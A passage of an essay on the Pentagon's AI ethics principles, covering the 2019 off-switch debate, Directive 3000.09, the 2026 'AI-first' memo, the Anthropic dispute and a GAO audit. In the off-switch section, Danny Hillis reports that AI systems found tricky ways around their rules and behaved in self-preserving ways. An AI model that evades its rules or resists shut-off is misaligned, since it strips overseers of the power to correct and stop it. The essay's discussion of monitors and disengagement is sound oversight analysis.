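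The fourth principle, *reliable*, requires a defined "domain of use" and testing within it throughout a system's life. Ordinary testing compares a system with its specification, and the result holds as long as the system stays the same, but a system that keeps learning can change after it passes. Its domain may also be hard to define, and if it makes predictions, there may be no known right answer to compare them with. Some checking would have to happen while the system runs. The board thought thorough testing of several AI systems working together "may in fact be impossible" because they have so many possible states. It wanted the strictest assurance where lives were at stake and accepted little or none where nothing was at risk.

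The *governable* principle covers what happens when a system fails. The system should detect when it has moved outside its domain, then ask a human operator for guidance or stop. Designers should list the ways it could fail and build it so that they can isolate or interrupt it safely. The board conceded that "humans cannot be 'in the loop' all the time", because of the cost and the number and speed of interactions.

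Imagine a program that watches the road outside a military base and warns guards about vehicles that may carry bombs. To be responsible, the officials who approve it must measure how often it is wrong, and the base commander must know that figure before guards act on its warnings. If guards shoot a harmless driver, investigators examine all these people's decisions. To make the program equitable, the developers check whether it wrongly flags local minibuses because few appeared in its training footage. Traceability means keeping a record of that footage and a log of every warning. If testers have tried the program only in desert daylight, the base cannot treat it as reliable at night or in snow. A governable version has a separate monitor that cuts it off if it suddenly flags every vehicle, or a switch that lets a guard do so.

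### The off switch

The board met at Georgetown University on 31 October 2019 to vote on the principles. The draft "governable" principle called for the ability to "disengage or deactivate deployed systems" that showed unintended behaviour, but did not specify who or what would do it. The Defense Innovation Board's *Open Meeting Minutes* (2019) record a debate about "the off switch question" among seven members, including Schmidt. Danny Hillis, a computer theorist who had pressed the issue, joined by telephone, and technical problems made the discussion harder.

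Hillis said the AI systems he built found "very tricky ways around the rules I try to put on them", and that some of their behaviour was in effect self-preserving. He considered this one of their most dangerous features and wanted the text to state plainly that a human could switch a system off.

According to Breaking Defense, Milo Medin, the Google vice president, told reporters that the Pentagon should be able to detect problems and shut systems down automatically. The safety device did not need to be intelligent. Simple software with fixed rules could supervise the AI, or hardware could make certain actions physically impossible, much as a mechanism on early fighter planes stopped the guns from firing when a propeller blade was in the way. Medin thought the draft already allowed for a human to intervene, but Hillis "felt very strongly that the word human should be in there".

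The members settled on "human or automated disengagement or deactivation" and approved all five principles unanimously. The wording included the word Hillis wanted, but the "or" means a system with only an automatic cut-off would comply. Brookings' *Assessing ethical AI principles in defense* suggested the debate had centred on speed, since a weapon slow enough for a person to stop might be too slow to be useful. The supporting document gives another reason for not requiring a complete off switch. The Pentagon already has systems that it cannot turn off or recall after a certain point, and a higher standard for AI "could constrain the Department". Even so, the board wrote that concerns about AI learning to disobey commands were "not unreasonable".

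### The text the Pentagon adopted

Deasy and Lieutenant General Jack Shanahan, the director of the Joint AI Center, announced the adopted principles on 24 February 2020. Jack Shanahan is not the Patrick Shanahan who had signed the memo creating the center. GovCIO Media's *Defense Department Officially Adopts AI Ethics Principles* called the list "just about identical" to the board's. The five headings were the same, but the Pentagon had reworded every principle. The adopted wording below comes from Lopez (2020), *DOD adopts 5 principles of artificial intelligence ethics*.

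| Principle | Board, October 2019 | Pentagon, February 2020 |
|---|---|---|
| Responsible | "Human beings should" use appropriate judgment and answer for a system's development, deployment, use and "outcomes" | "DOD personnel will" use appropriate judgment "and care" and answer for development, deployment and use |
| Equitable | "Avoid unintended bias" that would inadvertently harm people | "Minimize unintended bias", with no mention of harm |
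| Traceable | AI engineering advanced enough to give "technical experts" an appropriate understanding | Development and deployment that give "relevant personnel" an appropriate understanding |
| Reliable | A defined "domain of use", with tests of safety, security and "robustness" | Defined "uses", with tests of safety, security and "effectiveness" |
| Governable | "Human or automated" shut-off for "unintended escalatory or other behavior" | Ability to shut off systems that show "unintended behavior" |

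Some changes made the text stronger. "Should" became "will" in every principle that had used it. The traceability principle now applied to each AI capability instead of to the state of the Pentagon's engineering, and it referred to "relevant personnel", who can include commanders and operators as well as technical experts. The "governable" principle now covered unintended consequences of any kind, instead of only the "harm or disruption" in the board's version.

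The most serious change was the removal of "outcomes". Pentagon staff remain responsible for developing, deploying and using AI, but no longer expressly for the results, and that responsibility had been the point of the board's first principle. Replacing "robustness" with "effectiveness" also weakened the text, because a system can be effective in normal conditions and still fail when an enemy feeds it misleading data. "Minimize" is a lower standard than "avoid", though a more realistic one, since the board had written that every system has some bias.

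Hillis's amendment lasted less than four months. The final principle dropped "human or automated", so, like the draft he had objected to, it did not specify who or what would shut a system down. It also dropped "escalatory". Unintended behaviour includes escalation, but the board had named it separately because it feared that fast systems could widen a conflict before anyone intervened.

The board had attached 12 recommendations to its principles. The Pentagon followed the first by formally adopting the principles. It partly followed the tenth, that the Joint AI Center should check how the department applied them, by giving the center the job of coordinating their application. The board itself continued to work on the eighth, which called for better methods of testing AI. The Defense Innovation Board's *Open Meeting Minutes* (2020) show that it was planning a project on the subject in March.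 Nextgov's *Defense Innovation Board Adopts AI Testing, Digital Workforce Recruitment Resolutions* (2020) reported that it passed a resolution on AI testing in September.

Adopting the principles did not in itself carry out the board's other recommendations, which included a steering committee under the Deputy Secretary, AI training across the department, an annual safety conference, several research programmes and a classification of AI uses by risk. Brookings considered the risk classification one of the board's most consequential ideas because it would let the Pentagon adopt mature, low-risk tools quickly and examine dangerous ones more closely.

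### Criticisms of the principles

Lucy Suchman, an anthropologist who studies AI in warfare, took part in the board's expert sessions. When the Pentagon adopted the principles, she called them "a bit of an ethics-washing project" and objected that the word "appropriate" was "open to a lot of interpretations" (PBS's *Pentagon adopts new ethical principles for using AI in war*). The board had taken the word from Directive 3000.09 without making it more precise.

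The US government had defended the word in 2016, at international talks on autonomous weapons. Its delegation argued that no "one-size-fits-all" standard could work, because the right amount of human judgment depends on what the weapon does, how its operator controls it, whether civilians are nearby and how far conditions may change. Shanahan argued similarly in 2020 that the principles were broad to avoid tying soldiers to specific rules that new technology would make obsolete.

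This is a good argument against one rule for every weapon, but it does not rule out different standards for different kinds of weapon. The board's proposed risk classification could have supplied them. Without such standards, officials can call almost any level of human involvement appropriate, and outsiders have little to check that judgment against. The Next Web (2020) similarly complained that the Pentagon promised to reduce bias without explaining how it would do so.

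The principles also permit autonomous weapons. Campaigners wanted a treaty banning them, but the board required only that people remain responsible for what such weapons do. Breaking Defense noted that this could conceivably allow a "killer robot", as long as its designers and commanders answered for any atrocity. McQuade replied that the board was as concerned with non-combat systems as with weapons. The same rule would cover a medical robot that injected the wrong drug.

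The disagreement is over whether responsibility is enough when no person decides on the individual attack. The board held that a commander's choice must be informed, but it also accepted that some combinations of AI systems may be impossible to test fully. A commander cannot be well informed about behaviour that nobody has been able to test. The board therefore said the Pentagon should not use a system whose full deployment could lead to unintended harm. That standard is strict if officials apply it, but it appears only in the supporting document, not in the principle the Pentagon adopted.

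Officials' statements lend some support to Suchman's charge of "ethics-washing". Marcuse hoped the principles would reassure companies, and Shanahan said in 2020 that they were helping to win back the technology industry's support. The board, whose chairman had led Google's parent company, described the Pentagon in its report as "a deeply ethical organization" and said the principles were not meant to "restrict the Department's capabilities".

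But a wish to reassure engineers does not make the principles empty. The board invited some of its likely critics, and it acknowledged in its supporting document that existing tests are poorly suited to systems that learn. By the time the Pentagon adopted the principles, other companies had already replaced Google on Maven, so it did not need them to keep the project going. The criticism is more convincing of the adopted text, which contains no deadlines, measurements or penalties.

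## Carter's rule on human judgment, and the principles since 2020

Carter had considered who answers for a machine's mistakes long before the board wrote its principles. On 21 November 2012, as Deputy Secretary, he signed Directive 3000.09, the Pentagon's policy on autonomy in weapon systems. In his essay *The Moral Dimension of AI-Assisted Decision-Making*, Carter (2022) described the worry behind it. He had imagined facing news cameras the morning after an airstrike on terrorists had killed bystanders, and telling reporters, "It's tragic, but it's not our fault: the machine did it." He wrote that people would rightly find that answer immoral.

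The directive requires designers of autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons to let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". Carter avoided the phrase "man in the loop", which suggests a person approving each shot. He called that "technically ignorant and utterly infeasible", because such machines are meant to work faster and more accurately than people, often out of contact with them. An anti-aircraft missile, for example, steers to its target using a camera or radar in its nose and software that engineers wrote and tested years earlier. Carter wanted "other more practical forms" of human judgment built into weapons.

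He was right about the missile, but it is an easy case because someone has normally picked out the enemy aircraft before launch, and the missile only has to reach it. A weapon that chooses its own target after launch makes a decision that a person used to make.

### Carter's proposals

Most of the essay is about engineering. An AI system reaches its conclusions through a vast number of small calculations that people usually cannot trace, so Carter did not expect transparency to make anyone accountable. He wanted ethical behaviour to be a design requirement from the start. He argued that the government should fund research on it, because companies would spend too little "until some terrible wrong occurs", and should then use its power as a customer to demand it. In his experience, specialists who insisted that something was impossible usually managed it once a buyer made it a condition of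 sale.

He also wanted more than one qualified person to check sensitive systems, as the rules for handling nuclear weapons require. Two people trained in the same specialty must be present whenever anyone moves or repairs a bomb, and even the Secretary of Defense may not be alone with one. As an example of failure, he cited the Boeing 737 Max, which crashed twice after its designers reportedly dropped a requirement for two separate sensor inputs to the flight controls. Companies will not show each other how their AI works, so he proposed common standards, with the government helping to certify that products met them. A second AI could help by running a system on huge numbers of inputs and looking for odd results.

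Auditors should also examine the data. They would ask where it came from, who labelled it, whether it was out of date or left out a minority, and whether it matched what the system would encounter in use. The amount of scrutiny needed would depend on the system's application. Showing people the wrong advertisement does little harm, but a similar error rate in a weapon or a hospital could kill.

Carter thought an occasional tragic error would be defensible if developers had used these techniques with care. An official could then tell reporters what people had done to prevent the error, instead of blaming the machine. These proposals are more specific than the board's principles. But an automated search finds faults only in the situations it tries, and the board doubted that anyone could fully test several AI systems working together. The two-person rule also suits a bomb, whose design seldom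 changes, better than software that its makers revise every few weeks.

In the essay, Carter listed the Defense Innovation Board among the links he had built to the technology industry, but he did not mention the board's AI principles, which the Pentagon had adopted two years earlier.

### What the directive allows

When Carter was Secretary, people often asked him whether there would be autonomous lethal weapons. He wrote that he answered no, because the Pentagon would not use "truly autonomous systems" to apply lethal force.

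The directive contains no such ban. Michael Horowitz, then the Pentagon's head of emerging capabilities policy, told reporters in 2023 that it "does not prohibit the development of any particular weapon system", Breaking Defense reported. The Pentagon defines an autonomous weapon system as one that, once activated, can select and engage targets without further action by an operator. The military may build one that meets the directive's requirements, though some designs need an additional senior review before formal development and again before fielding, according to the Department of Defense.

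Carter's "no" went further than the directive he signed. He may have used "truly autonomous" to mean a weapon outside all human judgment, which the directive does rule out. If so, his answer was accurate but did not cover many of the weapons that worry campaigners. He may also have been describing how he intended to use his own authority, which would not have bound his successors.

The board's "responsible" principle borrowed from the directive, which is a rule for weapon designers. The directive's 2023 text, the Department of Defense's *DoDD 3000.09 ("Autonomy in weapon systems")*, excludes cyber capabilities and unarmed vehicles, whereas the principle makes people answerable for all the Pentagon's AI. A weapon could comply with the directive's sentence on human judgment even if nobody had settled who is to blame when it kills the wrong people. The principle deals more directly with the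 problem Carter described in his imagined press conference, especially in the board's original version, which mentions "outcomes".

### From principles to procedures

The Pentagon spent the next three years turning the principles into procedures. DIU's 2021 guidelines applied them to its own contracts, an approach close to Carter's idea of making ethics a condition of purchase. That May the Deputy Secretary reaffirmed the principles and set six priorities for carrying them out, under the name Responsible AI. A 2022 implementation plan listed 64 tasks and assigned each to a part of the department, according to GAO's *Artificial Intelligence*, an audit published in October 2026. The new Chief Digital and AI Office, which had absorbed the Joint AI Center, would provide guidance, and the armed services and agencies would do most of the work. The department expected the plan to speed up the use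 of AI, because people hesitate to use tools they do not trust.

Directive 3000.09 also needed updating because it predated both the principles and the Joint AI Center, as Horowitz pointed out in FedScoop's *Pentagon’s autonomous weapon rules might be in for a revamp*. The January 2023 revision lengthened it from 15 pages to 24. According to Breaking Defense, it added a requirement that new weapons programmes follow the ethical principles, a flowchart of go/no-go decisions, and a working group to oversee the process. GovConWire's *DoD Updates Autonomy in Weapon Systems Directive* noted that developers of weapons that use AI must also follow the 2022 plan. A Pentagon official called the revision "a clarification, not a major change", and it set no major new limits on autonomous weapons. But it made the principles part of a process that can stop a weapon from going ahead, which the 2020 text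 had lacked.

### The January 2026 memo

On 9 January 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered the military to become an "AI-first" force. In his memo (Department of War, 2026), he described military AI as a race in which "speed wins". He wrote that private companies were improving their models so quickly that the Pentagon could not work with versions months or years old. He wanted the newest models in use within 30 days of their public release.

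Hegseth told the department to treat moving too slowly as a greater danger than "imperfect alignment", meaning AI behaviour that doesn't fully match what people intend. He offered no estimate of either risk. Falling behind a well-armed enemy is a real danger, and slow approval can also lead to deaths, but the balance surely differs between a program that drafts memos and one that helps choose targets. Thirty days would also leave little time for the independent checks Carter had proposed.

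The memo has a section on Responsible AI, with the subtitle "Out with Utopian Idealism, In with Hard-Nosed Realism". It contains four instructions:

- The Pentagon must not use models with ideological "tuning" that keeps them from giving objectively truthful answers. The Chief Digital and AI Office had 90 days to set benchmarks for objectivity, which would become a main criterion in buying AI.
- The Pentagon must use models "free from usage policy constraints that may limit lawful military applications".
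- Within 180 days, by 8 July 2026, officials had to put standard "any lawful use" language into every contract for AI services.
- The Chief Digital and AI Office must bring all existing AI policy into line with the memo.

Hegseth did not mention the 2020 principles or Directive 3000.09. His section on Responsible AI does not cover human judgment, testing or the ability to shut a system down, which were central to the board's work. Responsible AI previously meant that the Pentagon had to show that its AI was safe and that people were accountable for it. The new instructions mainly limit what suppliers may build into a model and which military uses they may forbid.

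In the same memo, Hegseth created a "Barrier Removal Board" that meets monthly and can waive any requirement not set by law. Carter had given DIUx a way to seek similar waivers, but Hegseth's board covers AI across the department. Hegseth also listed testing and certification among the "blockers" to eliminate. The principles and Directive 3000.09 are policy, not law, so the board appears able to waive the requirements in both.

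### The dispute with Anthropic

Anthropic, which makes the AI model Claude, wanted assurances that the military would not use Claude for autonomous weapons or mass surveillance of Americans. Constantin (2026) recounted in *Anthropic asks the full appeals court to rehear its Pentagon case* that the government refused to accept any restrictions. The Pentagon designated the company a supply-chain risk.

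On 25 September 2026, a federal appeals court in Washington voted two to one to uphold the Pentagon's designation of Anthropic as a supply chain risk, finding "ample support" for it (Stanciuc (2026), *Appeals court upholds Pentagon supply chain risk label on Anthropic*). The majority accepted that Anthropic's ability to influence its models was a security risk, according to the law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer. In August, a federal court in California had ruled that a parallel designation under a different law was unconstitutional retaliation for the company's speech.

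On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case. It argued that the ruling gave the Secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors, even without evidence of hostility or bad motive (Bot Mutiny, *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label*, 2026). The court had not decided on the request by 20 November, when Morse predicted that it would probably agree (*The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, 2026).

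A good argument for the Pentagon's position on contracts is that an elected government, unlike a software supplier, answers to voters for how it fights. But an "any lawful use" clause only loosely limits autonomous weapons, because the Pentagon can rewrite the main American rule on them, Directive 3000.09, without Congress. A company that accepts the clause has to trust the Pentagon to keep its own policy.

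### Rewriting the directive

President Trump ordered a new version of the directive on 5 June 2026. His memorandum, NSPM-11, gave the Pentagon 90 days to produce it and required yearly reviews after that, according to CSIS's *Defining Autonomy*. The stated aims included eliminating "unnecessary barriers to rapid deployment" and adapting commercial and open-source AI for military use. The Washington Examiner's *Trump's AI mandate* noted that Trump also told the Pentagon to preserve the chain of command.

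Senator Ruben Gallego (2026), an Arizona Democrat, wrote to Hegseth a week later. He warned that a hurried revision could endanger American troops and their allies by shortening testing or leaving commanders less room for judgment. Other Democrats in Congress feared that the administration, which had recently used AI in large operations in Venezuela and Iran, wanted to weaken safety rules and reduce human involvement (NOTUS's *The U.S. Military’s AI Policy Is Up For Debate*).

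Other proposals concerned the directive's definitions. Tan (2026), in *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul*, argued for updating them. CSIS, a Washington research institute, proposed counting the software that combines sensor data and selects targets as a weapon system in its own right. This would close an important gap. If a program picks the targets and a person launches each strike, the program has shaped the decision to kill even though the weapon itself may not be autonomous.

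Congress took up both issues in its drafts of the 2027 defence policy bill. The House version would require guidelines for AI that recommends targets or otherwise influences decisions about using force, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Congress Wants Controls on How AI is Used for Targeting and Planning*. A Senate committee voted to write Carter's standard of "appropriate levels of human judgment" into law, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules*. If the provision became law, the standard would be one of the limits on "any lawful use", and no Secretary could remove it alone.

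The 90-day deadline passed in early September. It is unclear whether the Pentagon issued the new version on time, so the directive's current wording is uncertain, but Trump ordered it updated, not repealed.

### The 2026 audit

The 2020 principles are still official policy. Congress asked GAO to check how well the Pentagon was implementing them, and in its audit of 14 October 2026, GAO described Responsible AI as the department's approach to doing so.

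Between June and August 2025, GAO surveyed ten parts of the department, including the Army, Navy, Air Force, Marine Corps, Space Force and Cyber Command, and asked each about one use of AI. The uses included automatic target recognition and AI agents. *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed* (Eisner, 2026) also mentioned a system for seeing through camouflage. The Pentagon had counted 378 uses of AI by February 2026, and officials thought the true number was higher. GAO cautioned that its ten cases could not represent them all.

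The answers varied widely. EconoTimes' *GAO Finds Uneven Oversight Across 10 Pentagon AI Use Cases* (2026) gives the main results:

| Question | Answers from the ten components |
|---|---|
| Did any requirements for the system match the Responsible AI priorities? | Four said none did |
| Had the office identified operational risks? | Six had, four had not |
| Would anyone monitor the system's outputs continuously after deployment? | Seven said yes, three did not know |
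| Had the component set up oversight bodies in its guidance, or begun to? | Nine had |

The answers on monitoring are the most troubling, because the "reliable" and "governable" principles both depend on monitoring. According to Bot Mutiny's *Pentagon Responsible AI* (2026), the Marine Corps also reported that Responsible AI tools were not available on classified systems, and the Air Force said it had too little information about the data or algorithms behind its suppliers' proprietary models. Carter had wanted government certification to solve the latter problem.

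The central programme was also short of staff and direction. Its coordinating council did not meet from late 2024 until August 2025 because officials were busy with other work, including a toolkit for generative AI. Four components told GAO they had run into problems during those months that the council could have helped with. By February 2026, the Responsible AI division had filled only three of its ten authorised posts, a figure also reported in *Pentagon AI oversight office struggles to keep pace with department’s ambitions* (Oliverio, 2026). In April 2026, 29 of the 64 tasks in the 2022 plan were unfinished.

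Most of these gaps predate Hegseth's memo. The council stopped meeting before Trump returned to office, and GAO finished its survey five months before the memo. The Pentagon had neglected its own plan while still officially committed to it. But the new emphasis on speed could make the gaps harder to close, because the offices that must test and monitor AI will have more of it to check.

GAO recommended that the Pentagon deal with the staff shortage and give the council a charter setting out its duties and how often it must meet. It also suggested that Congress consider ordering the department to carry out GAO's earlier recommendations on AI. The Pentagon agreed to both new recommendations in an email, but officials had told GAO that they were unlikely to fill the vacancies while the office was restructuring. In August 2025 the Pentagon had moved the office from the Deputy Secretary's direct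 supervision to that of the under secretary for research and engineering.

A month after the audit, on 13 November, the Pentagon renamed the Chief Digital and AI Office the Super Intelligence Office (Newsroom America's *Department of War Renames CDAO as Super Intelligence Office* (2026)). Trump had ordered federal agencies to replace the term "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence". The new name does not change existing regulations, according to *Questions about DOD's frontier AI organization linger after Trump-ordered rebrand* (Vincent, 2026). But the office's redesigned website listed only its top two officials, and Pentagon spokespeople would not confirm who ran Maven, now its main AI system for command and intelligence. Savan Kong, a former Pentagon official, told Vincent that this "isn't a minor detail", since troops, companies and Congress need to know who is accountable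 for the system.
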